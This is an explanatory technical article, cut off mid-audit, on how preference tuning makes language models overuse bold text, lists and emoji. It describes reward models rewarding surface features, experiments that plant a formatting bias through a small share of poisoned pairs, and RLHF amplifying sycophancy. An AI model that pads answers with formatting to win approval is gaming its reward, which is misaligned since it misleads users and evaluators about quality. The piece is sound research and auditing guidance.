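# Formatting artifacts in preference-tuned language models: how they arise, how to detect them, and whether they signal quality

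## What preference tuning is and what counts as a formatting artifact

Preference tuning is a stage of language model training in which developers give the model pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labeled, and adjust it to write more answers like the better ones. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and usually instruction tuning, in which it learns to answer a request instead of continuing it. The best-known form of preference tuning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. In recent recipes, the late stages of training also include reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, which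 takes a growing share of the computing power.

Preference tuning can change a model's style a lot. Lambert shows answers to the same question from two versions of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The version without preference tuning wrote four paragraphs of prose. The preference-tuned version gave similar information in a few short paragraphs and thirteen list items, each opening with a bold phrase.

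A *formatting artifact* is a surface feature, such as a list, that a model produces because it was associated with approval in training, whether or not it helps the reader.

### From two answers to a tuned model

Suppose a user asks how to rename a file on Linux, and the developers sample two answers. One gives the right command in a plain sentence. The other gives the same command in a two-step list with bold text and a green tick. A rater marks the list as better. The two answers and the rater's label form a *preference pair*, in which the list is the *chosen response* and the plain sentence is the *rejected response*.

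Developers then usually train a *reward model* on many such pairs. This is a language model with a new final layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. The Bradley-Terry model, a rule from the statistics of paired comparisons, links scores to labels. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$,

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

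where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training minimizes $-\log P$ over all pairs, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Only the difference matters, so a score of 4 means nothing until one knows what a rival answer to the same prompt would get. The label also comes without a reason. In the Linux example the two answers differ only in formatting, and formatting is all that the reward model can use to tell them apart.

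Reinforcement learning is the classic way to put the scores to use. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

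Here $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started from. The second term is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one, and $\beta$ controls how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety.

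The exact solution to this objective is a model whose $\pi(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write two answers, and the reward model scores one of them a single point higher. The ideal tuned model writes the higher-scoring answer about 7 times as often as the other when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as often when $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty limits how strongly tuning favors high-scoring answers, whether or not they deserve their scores.

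Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution above around, so that the score becomes $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, which leaves a loss that developers can minimize directly on the pairs:

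$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

Best-of-n sampling, by contrast, doesn't change the model's weights. The model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

A developer can also prompt an ordinary language model to pick the better of two answers. A model used this way is called an *LLM judge*. The term *preference model* covers both reward models and LLM judges.

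### What the rater sees and what the model reads

A chat window normally converts markup into a display. The model never handles the display; it reads and writes the characters underneath. The preferred answer in the Linux example might look like this as raw text, in the common notation called Markdown:

```
Use the **mv** command:

1. Open a terminal.
2. Type **mv old.txt new.txt** ✅
```

The rater sees this:

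> Use the **mv** command:
>
> 1. Open a terminal.
> 2. Type **mv old.txt new.txt** ✅

The same display can come from HTML, the markup language of web pages:

```
<p>Use the <b>mv</b> command:</p>
<ol>
<li>Open a terminal.</li>
<li>Type <b>mv old.txt new.txt</b> ✅</li>
</ol>
```

A human rater whose interface renders both notations sees the same answer in the two versions. A reward model receives two different strings and may score them differently. An LLM judge also normally receives the raw characters, so it compares asterisks and tags rather than the rendered layouts a person would see.

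The features at issue in an audit look like this in the text and on the screen:

| Feature | In the text | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | `**word**` or `<b>word</b>` | Heavier type |
| Header | `# Title` or `<h1>Title</h1>` | A larger line above a passage |
| List | Lines opening with `-` or `1.`, or `<li>` tags | Indented bullets or numbers |
| Emoji | A pictorial character | The picture |
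| Other HTML tags | `<p>`, `<br>` and others | Paragraphs and line breaks, or the bare tag if the interface does not render HTML |
| Link | Words in square brackets, then an address in round ones; or an `<a>` tag | Words the reader can click |
| Citation marker | A number in brackets, or in a superscript tag, after a claim | A small number pointing to a source |

Researchers often study formatting alongside other traits that are easy to copy. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examines bold text, lists, emojis and links together with length, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. Length needs particular care because formatted answers are often longer.

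### Where the pairs come from

Labels come from four main kinds of source, and each brings its own formatting habits.

Paid annotators follow written instructions. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA collected more than 40,000 pairs of responses. Three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale with no option for a tie, and justified each choice in a sentence or two. The team averaged the three judgments that agreed most closely. Instructions can steer annotators towards or away from presentation. Annotators for an earlier dataset in the same series had guidance to focus on substance, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports that only 5.9% of their written justifications mentioned style. This is mildly reassuring, but people write down the reasons they are aware of, and a tidy layout could sway an annotator who then explains the choice by the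 answer's clarity.

Arena voters get no such instructions. An arena is a public website where anyone can type a prompt, read two anonymous answers side by side and vote. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe the French government's arena in *compar:IA*. By February 2026 it had gathered more than 250,000 votes from unpaid users, who need no account. They warn that answers that are longer, sound more confident or use more emoji may win votes over answers with about equally good information, and that some voters may not read both answers carefully.

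Forum upvotes are a large source of preference pairs because they already rank the answers to any question that has several. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) describes an early method, which scores each answer as $\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})$, rounded, plus one if the person who asked accepted it. An accepted answer with 15 upvotes scores 5 and an unaccepted one with 3 upvotes scores 2, so the first becomes the chosen response. This method produced 5.8 million training pairs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, later built about 15 million from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

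People who write on such sites have their own markup habits. In *Studying and Recommending Information Highlighting in Stack Overflow Answers*, Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched 31 million answers from Stack Overflow, StackExchange's site for programmers, and found highlighting in 47.6% of them. Code formatting was the most common kind, appearing in 38.5% of answers, while bold appeared in 11.3%. Users can write in Markdown or HTML, so a dataset built from forum text can contain HTML tags unless its makers convert them.

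LLM judges are the cheapest source of preference labels. For UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, four models answered each of about 64,000 prompts, and GPT-4 graded the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. An LLM judge tends to favor answers that resemble its own, which have a characteristic style. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but more biased. Across thousands of human raters, individual formatting preferences partly cancel out, though preferences that most raters share do not. With a single LLM judge, a preference for bold text repeats across the whole dataset.

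The features that go with approval therefore differ between datasets. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted simple linear preference models to two of them, using fifty plain-language descriptions of answers as inputs. In HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, clear, distinct sections were among the strongest positive features. In SHP, which draws on Reddit votes, the strongest included surprise, length and a playful tone. Many open datasets merge several sources, so an average over the whole dataset can hide opposite preferences in different sources.

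### Predicting, causing and improving

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that a feature predicts the preference label, that it causes the preference, and that it makes the answer better.

A feature *predicts the label* if chosen responses have it more often than rejected ones. Counting is enough to establish this, but the explanation may have nothing to do with formatting. In arenas, and in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, two different models write the two answers. If the more accurate model also uses more bold text, bold text will predict approval even if raters care only about accuracy. Formatting could also predict approval on forums, where Ahmed and colleagues noticed that users often add highlighting when they revise a post, so an answer that draws many readers could gain both votes and formatting.

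A feature *causes the preference* if adding or removing it, with everything else fixed, changes the verdict. Testing this requires a *matched pair*, two versions of one answer meant to differ only in that feature. To make these pairs, *SteerRM* (2026) had a language model write an answer in Markdown and then remove the markup without changing the wording. An automatic check confirmed that no markup remained in the plain versions, and a manual reading of 50 random pairs found no change in meaning. If a reward model scores the two versions differently, the formatting caused the difference.

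A reward model's preferences can differ from those of the people whose votes trained it. If the responses people chose happened to contain more bold text, the model may score bold text higher even if it had no effect on their votes, because the model learns only from the correlation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traced preference models' excessive reliance on features such as structure and length to such imbalances between chosen and rejected responses.

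A feature *makes the answer better* if it helps the reader by some standard other than the preference itself, such as finding the right step sooner or making fewer mistakes. Numbered steps can plausibly do this for a recipe, but they don't improve a wrong answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a user who asks for the fastest way to become an electrician in the United States. The chosen response is one short paragraph that lists a high-school diploma, an apprenticeship of four to five years, and a licensing exam. The rejected response is an elaborate numbered list that proposes a degree in electrical engineering.

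RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, measures that contrast. Each correct and each incorrect answer comes in three styles: short text, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026, *Patterning in Practice*). Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. In the three "Easy" comparisons the correct answer has the richer style, in the three "Normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "Hard" ones the incorrect answer has the richer style. A model that judges content should do about equally well on all nine. But the reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on ordinary preference data scored 87.6% on Easy and 42.4% on Hard, below the 50% expected from guessing. The styles differ in length as well as markup, so the drop is not due to Markdown alone. The test also scores only correctness, so it doesn't show whether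 Markdown makes a correct answer easier to use.

A formatting *artifact* is a feature that a model produces because that feature predicted approval in its training data. It can be useful, useless or harmful. A preference model has a *bias* toward a feature if the feature raises an answer's score by more than its improvement to the answer justifies. Slightly preferring a readable list of steps to the same steps run together is not bias in this sense, but preferring a wrong list to a right sentence is. A feature is a *quality signal* if it provides evidence about how good an answer is, by a standard independent of the preference label. The feature may improve the answer itself, or careful writers may simply use it more often. In the second case, adding the feature to a careless answer doesn't improve it, and the feature stops being a quality signal once a model has learned to add it everywhere.

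## How a feature of the training pairs becomes a habit of the model

A mild preference in the training pairs can become a near-universal habit in the tuned model. If lists are more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, the reward model learns to score lists higher. Tuning then makes the model write more of whatever scores higher, and adding a list usually takes a much smaller change than finding a better answer.

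### How the reward model comes to favor lists

Suppose a reward model could detect only whether an answer contains a list. Its score would be $r = wf$, where the feature $f$ is 1 if the answer contains a list and 0 otherwise, and training would just have to find the weight $w$. Only *discordant pairs*, in which exactly one of the two answers has the feature, would affect $w$. In the many other pairs, both answers would get the same score whatever $w$ is.

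If the answer with the list wins a share $p$ of the discordant pairs, the average loss on those pairs is

$$-p\ln\sigma(w) - (1-p)\ln\sigma(-w).$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(w) = p$, which means $w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $p$ is 65.5%, a figure whose source is given in the section on testing reward models and judges, the weight is $\ln(0.655/0.345)$, or about 0.64.

A real reward model reads the whole answer, so it could in principle score the content and ignore the list. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out what happens instead. They studied DPO on a simplified model whose log-probabilities are a weighted sum of features. Some features determine which answer people prefer, and others merely accompany it. In this setting DPO amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the chosen and the rejected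 response, so the result carries over to a reward model built on the same features. With one feature of each kind, and as long as score differences stay small, the weight on the formatting feature is proportional to

$$\overline{q^2}\,\bar f \;-\; \overline{qf}\,\bar q.$$

Here $q$ is the chosen response's quality minus the rejected response's quality, $f$ is the same difference for the formatting feature, and a bar means the average over all pairs. The first term grows when chosen responses have more formatting than rejected ones. The second term subtracts the part of that imbalance that quality can account for.

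The two terms cancel exactly if raters choose on quality alone, in the way the Bradley-Terry model describes, and the model being trained can measure quality without error. Lists then get no weight, even if good answers contain more of them. Moya and colleagues' theorem that formatting generally gets some weight therefore depends on a departure from these conditions. Real data depart from them in at least two ways. Raters may like lists for their own sake, and quality is hard to measure. Checking a date or a proof takes far more knowledge than detecting a line that opens with a hyphen. If good answers tend to contain lists, the model can use lists as a proxy for whatever part of the quality it fails to detect.

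The formula can also give the opposite result. If better answers contain more lists, but chosen and rejected responses contain them equally often, the first term is zero and the second makes the weight on lists negative. Raters must have disliked lists in answers of equal quality, and the model learns to avoid lists.

Collecting more pairs from the same source doesn't remove the weight on formatting, because that weight depends on averages over the population of pairs. Ten times as many pairs would only give a more precise estimate of the same weight. Formatting also begins to count from the first update, before the model has learned about quality, because at the start of DPO training the push on each feature is proportional to its average imbalance between chosen and rejected responses.

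Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, built a dataset with this kind of flaw. They took pairs of safe and unsafe answers, always labeled the safe one as preferred, and inserted copies of an emoji into both, usually more into the safe one. They then tested a small Llama model on pairs in which the safe answer usually had fewer emojis. Even with 500 randomly selected corrective pairs added to the training data, the model ranked the safe answer first only 59.3% of the time.

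### How a small weight becomes a large habit

The ideal tuned model from the previous section multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the results to sum to one. Now let the score be 0.64 for a list plus everything else the reward model responds to, and assume that "everything else" is independent of whether the answer has a list. Adding up the probabilities of all answers with lists, and dividing by the total for all answers without them, gives

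$$\frac{P_{\text{tuned}}(\text{list})}{P_{\text{tuned}}(\text{no list})} = e^{w/\beta} \cdot \frac{P_{\text{start}}(\text{list})}{P_{\text{start}}(\text{no list})}.$$

Tuning multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{w/\beta}$. A model that used lists in 10% of its answers starts with odds of 1 to 9. At $\beta = 0.5$ the multiplier is about 3.6, and the tuned model uses lists in about 29% of its answers. At $\beta = 0.1$ the multiplier is about 608, and the share rises to 98.5%.

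| Answers with lists before tuning | After tuning, $\beta = 1$ | After tuning, $\beta = 0.5$ | After tuning, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 86.0% |
| 10% | 17.4% | 28.6% | 98.5% |
| 50% | 65.5% | 78.3% | 99.8% |

At $\beta = 1$, a model that used lists half the time ends up using them 65.5% of the time, the rate at which lists won in the training pairs. Any smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the raters' preference. At $\beta = 0.1$, the model almost never writes a plain answer, even though raters chose the plain answer in about a third of discordant pairs. The result also depends on the starting rate, because training multiplies the model's odds of writing a list, and a model that never writes lists has odds of zero, which stay at zero.

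The KL penalty also explains why formatting is an easy way to raise the score, since the penalty is smaller for behavior that was already more common. Making a model always do something that it used to do with probability $p$ moves it by a Kullback-Leibler divergence of $\ln(1/p)$, which is 2.3 for lists at 10%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for putting a list in every answer is therefore 0.23, while the average score rises by 0.58, because nine answers in ten gain 0.64. For a hard question that the model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts, the penalty for always answering correctly is 0.69, three times as large.

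This comparison still gives content too much weight. A list works on almost any prompt, so learning to use one helps the model across nearly all of them, whereas fixing each wrong answer takes different knowledge. Zhang and colleagues explain the format biases they found in tuned models the same way, saying that changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving the answer.

### Where the calculation fails

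The least realistic assumption is that lists are independent of the rest of the score. Answers with lists also tend to be longer and to cover more points. If the reward model gives higher scores for length and coverage, lists will increase by more than the multiplier $e^{w/\beta}$ implies, and they may increase even if $w$ is zero. When the prompt asks for a poem or a condolence letter, answers with lists are probably worse, in which case using a single weight for all prompts is also wrong.

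Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a version that doesn't need the independence assumption. Their subject is agreement with a user's false beliefs, but the mathematics covers any feature that an answer either has or lacks. In the notation used here, the exact multiplier for the odds is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{list}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{no list}\big]},$$

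where both averages run over answers from the starting model to one prompt. (Readers who consult the original should note that its $\beta$ is the inverse of the KL coefficient, so a larger value there means stronger tuning.)

Because of the exponential, answers with very high scores dominate these averages when $\beta$ is small. Suppose that 90% of the list answers a model might write to some prompt each beat a plain answer 60% of the time, while the other 10% are unreadable and win 1% of the time. Lists win 54% of the comparisons overall, but their average score is slightly below the plain answer's because the unreadable ones score so low. Very gentle tuning would make lists slightly rarer. Tuning at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply their odds by about 52, because the tuned model would drop the unreadable lists and write far more of the others. The effect of strong tuning on a feature therefore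 can't be predicted from its win rate or its average score alone.

The value of $\beta$ is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the reward model's scores. Doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so two teams that both report $\beta = 0.1$ may be tuning at very different strengths if their reward models use different scales.

Finally, Shapira and colleagues assume a reward model trained on unlimited data and a tuned model flexible enough to match the formula exactly. Real tuning runs stop after a limited number of updates, usually well short of the optimum the formula describes, so the formula is more reliable on the direction of a change than on its size. The team tested the direction using prompts that expressed a false belief. They generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models.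 On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Best-of-n sampling increased agreement on those prompts as $n$ grew, and reduced it on the others.

### Planting a bias in a reward model

Zhang and colleagues tested the first step, from pairs to reward model, by deliberately adding a formatting bias to the training data. They started from UltraFeedback pairs in which GPT-4's scores for the two answers differed by more than one point, and removed the samples that contained the formatting under study. They then added a few pairs in which the chosen response had the formatting and the rejected response was the same answer without it. They trained each reward model from Llama-3-8B-it, a chat model made by Meta. To measure the bias, they scored 200 matched pairs per feature and counted how often the formatted version scored higher. With an unbiased reward model,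 it would score higher about half the time.

| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold, after adding bold pairs | Preference for lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | Not reported | 79.5% |

The base dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% of it is no more than about 500 pairs. That was enough to raise the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88.0% and for lists from 51.0% to 77.5%. With 200 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 7 points. The rise from 57.5% to 61.0% could be chance, but the larger rises could not.

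These pairs were unusually effective at teaching a bias because the two answers differed only in formatting, and the team had deleted the pairs that might have counteracted it. An ordinary dataset contains many discordant pairs, some favoring the formatted answer and some the plain one, so adding 500 more would probably have less effect. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a strong formatting bias from very few consistent examples, but not that 0.7% is enough in every dataset.

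In the first row, the reward model still preferred bold in 57.5% of tests, even with no bold text left in its training pairs. This may be chance, because the margin of error extends almost to 50%. Or the reward model may have inherited the preference from Llama-3-8B-it, which Meta had already preference-tuned. In that case, cleaning the pairs can't fully remove the bias.

The formula for the multiplier uses the size of the gap in scores, so win rates like these can't be put into it directly. A win rate of 88% on matched pairs measures how often the formatted version scored higher, but not by how much. A reward model could score the bold version higher in 88% of pairs by a trivial margin, and tuning would then have little effect.

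### From a biased reward model to a biased writer

Zhang and colleagues then tuned language models with these reward models. Their first experiment used offline DPO, in which developers collect all the pairs before training begins. Llama-3-8B-it wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked answers became the chosen and rejected responses. The KL coefficient was 0.1. They ran this experiment with each of four reward models: one trained without planted pairs, one biased toward bold, one toward lists, and one toward both.

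All four tuned models used more bold text and more lists than Llama-3-8B-it, which already used both often. The reward model with planted bold pairs led to a stronger habit of bold text. Surprisingly, the reward model without planted pairs also increased both features, although it had shown almost no preference for lists in the matched-pair test. A reward model can therefore pass that test and still make the tuned model's formatting heavier, probably because lists often appear in answers that score well for other reasons. If the most thorough of five answers is usually the one with a list, a reward model that scores only thoroughness will still pick it, and DPO will train the model to use lists as well as to be thorough.

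Best-of-n sampling had a milder effect. With the reward model biased toward both bold text and lists, the share of Llama-3-8B-it's selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as $n$ grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. The selection evidently depended mostly on things other than lists, because if the score had depended only on lists, picking the best of just four answers would have produced a list about 97% of the time.

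The second experiment compared offline DPO with methods that gather new answers during training. In each round of iterative DPO, the current model writes answers, the reward model ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The updated model then writes the answers for the next round. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose, does something similar in much smaller steps. The team used the reward model with both planted biases and started from Llama-3-8B-SFT, which had instruction tuning but no preference tuning and hardly ever used bold. Offline DPO trained on 60,000 prompts at once, while iterative DPO took three rounds of 20,000, so both methods made the same number of requests to the reward model.

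| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K (math) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Iterative DPO, RLHFlow | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |
| PPO, OpenRLHF | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% |

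The last two rows show models that Zhang and colleagues included for reference, from the open-source projects RLHFlow and OpenRLHF. These models had the same starting point but used reward models trained on more preference data and no planted pairs.

Offline DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 12 and the odds of a list by about 2.2. Iterative DPO multiplied them by about 99 and 3.4, and PPO by about 79 and 2.4. The odds of bold text grew by a much larger factor than the odds of a list, even though the reward model preferred bold text and lists about equally often in matched pairs (83% and 80%). Some of this difference may come from how large the score gaps were in those pairs, which the team didn't report.

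RLHFlow's model, included in the table for reference, used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the three models in the table that Zhang and colleagues had tuned with the biased reward model. This suggests that ordinary preference data, or an ordinary reward model trained on it, can lead a model to use bold text this often without any planted pairs.

The two right-hand columns show win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems. AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 judge to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, and it corrects the win rate for length but not for formatting. The win rate roughly doubled or tripled in every run. GSM8K accuracy rose by 3.6 points under iterative DPO and fell by 3.3 points under PPO. GSM8K tests only math, so the models may have improved in ways it doesn't measure. Still, a large gain with a judge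 and at most a small gain on checkable problems is what one would expect if formatting had contributed to the judge's verdicts.

### Why repeated rounds amplify more

Zhang and colleagues noticed that iterative DPO produced about as much bias in its first round, on 20,000 prompts, as offline DPO did on all 60,000. Extra prompts answered by the same starting model added little, which fits the finding that more pairs from the same source don't change the weight a feature gets. The bias grew when the model writing the answers changed.

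One reason is that discordant pairs become more common. The starting model used bold text in 0.37% of its answers. If that rate held for every prompt, only about 1.8% of sets of five answers would contain any bold text, so the reward model could rarely favor it. Once the model uses bold in 4.2% of answers, about 19% of sets contain some. The second round can therefore include about ten times as many examples that teach bold text as the first. Offline DPO doesn't have this increase because all its answers come from the starting model.

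The KL penalty is a second reason. After each round, the team replaced the reference model with the model that round had produced, a common choice that improved performance in earlier work. The penalty then limits how far the model can move in each round, but not in total. In the worked example with $\beta = 0.5$, one ideal round takes lists from 10% of answers to 29%. A second round starting from there multiplies the odds by 3.6 again and reaches 59%, and a third reaches 84%. Three rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ have the same effect as one round at $\beta = 0.17$. An auditor who is told only the KL coefficient should also ask how many times the developers reset the reference model.

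PPO is harder to compare because, although it also trains on fresh answers from the current model, its initial KL coefficient was 0.01, a tenth of the value for DPO. By the formula, this weaker penalty alone permits a far larger shift, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of fresh answers. The comparison between offline and iterative DPO is cleaner, although iterative DPO also updates its reference model.

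### Three bold sections against two

Formatting can vary in amount as well as being present or absent, and when the amount varies, preference tuning differs considerably from imitation. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed this with an experiment on the number of bold sections in an answer.

The researchers took prompts from an instruction-tuning dataset and added a request to include bolded sections. To produce the training answers, they asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for an exact number of sections, such as two or three, and checked the count with a program. This gave 16,384 training examples. They then trained the same model in two ways, with DPO and with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce a given answer. Before this training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 bold sections on test prompts.

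| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Average bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9 sections | – | 24.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3 sections | – | 4.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2 sections | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |

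Training the model to imitate answers with three bold sections lowered its average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three sections to two raised the average to 81.1, even though every answer in the training data had fewer sections than the model already wrote. In one published example, a mathematical answer went from 5 bold sections to 89, with most words in their own pair of asterisks. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of sections left it almost unchanged. The cause was therefore the difference between the two answers in each pair, not DPO itself or the presence of bold text in the data.

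This happens because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so nothing in it identifies three as the right number of bold sections. The model can keep lowering the loss by making responses with more bold sections more likely and those with fewer less likely. Only the KL penalty and the end of training limit this shift.

The result is limited as evidence about ordinary tuning. Every pair in the dataset differed in the same direction on the same feature, while real pairs differ in many ways at once. The prompts asked for bold sections, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit would spread to prompts that don't. The 81.1 figure comes from a learning rate and $\beta$ that the team chose by performance on validation prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on nine sections also overshot, reaching 24.6, so imitation can exaggerate a format too.

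Geng and colleagues' $\beta$ values of 5 and 10 aren't on the same scale as the 0.1 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so they aren't necessarily more cautious. Geng and colleagues used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length. For an answer of 300 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), a $\beta$ of 10 in this version is equivalent to about 0.03 in the standard one.

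What a model learns depends on how the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones, so an audit can't conclude that a dataset is safe just because its chosen responses are lightly formatted. The chosen responses in the experiment had only three bold sections, and training on the pairs still produced an absurd result. The next section therefore counts features in both the chosen and rejected responses.

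### Useful learning works the same way

Developers can't simply stop a model from learning from the differences between preferred and rejected answers, because this is also how preference tuning improves the model. Geng and colleagues took Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 without preference tuning, and trained it to prefer answers from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to answers from one with 1.5 billion. On average across eleven benchmarks, the larger Qwen model scored about as well as Tülu itself, and the smaller one scored much worse. Tülu's average nevertheless rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training the same starting model on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much stronger models, raised its average to 63.0.

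The team also proved a simplified version of the result for logistic regression, in which a student model learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. Each teacher's parameters combine a component that points toward the correct answer with some error. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the stronger one leaves a net push in the correct direction, even if both teachers are worse than the student, but it also leaves some of their errors. In a model with many parameters, random errors are mostly unrelated to the student's own mistakes, so they do little harm if training stops in time. A teacher's error is dangerous when it matches one of the student's and makes it worse.

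Larger chat models may format more heavily than smaller ones, so training a student to prefer their responses could increase its formatting even if it already formats too much. In one published Qwen pair, the question is about early human settlement. The chosen response is more detailed and presents the migrations as a numbered list with bold labels. The rejected response is a plain paragraph that contains a bizarre claim about the formation of the solar system. A model trained on this pair may learn to avoid bizarre claims, to give more detail, or to use bold labels.

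### A habit that spread beyond its source

Developers have seen similar amplification in products, and the best-documented case concerns vocabulary. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The words were especially common among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

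During reinforcement learning, OpenAI used a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. The company compared answers to the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin", and found that the signal tended to score the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. OpenAI had not meant to reward the words, but they had presumably appeared in some playful answers, and the signal rewarded them along with the playfulness.

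OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without those instructions. Formatting habits could spread in the same way, so a developer who rewards lists in recipes may also get more lists in condolence letters.

A habit can also spread to later models, because developers often train them on answers that earlier models wrote. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. For its coding tool Codex, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model not to mention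 them.

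## Auditing preference data before training

An auditor who has the preference pairs can check before training whether a formatting feature is more common in the preferred or the rejected answers. The basic audit has five steps: write a detector for the feature, run it on both answers in every pair, keep the pairs where only one answer has the feature, test whether the imbalance between preferred and rejected answers is larger than chance would explain, and check whether length or authorship accounts for it.

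### Counting one feature

A detector is a yes-or-no rule that a program can apply to the raw text of an answer. For bold, the rule might be "two asterisks, some words and two more asterisks, or a `<b>` or `<strong>` tag". Simple rules can easily flag the wrong text, because two asterisks also mean "to the power of" in Python, and a hash sign at the start of a line opens a header in Markdown but a comment in many programming languages. Detectors for prose formatting should therefore skip blocks of code, and the auditor should read perhaps fifty answers that the detector flagged and fifty that it didn't. The auditor should also count Markdown and HTML separately at first, because a reward model receives them as different strings.

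Each pair then falls into one of four groups. The numbers below are invented, for a dataset of 10,000 pairs:

| | Bold in the rejected response | No bold in the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| **Bold in the chosen response** | 600 | 420 |
| **No bold in the chosen response** | 280 | 8,700 |

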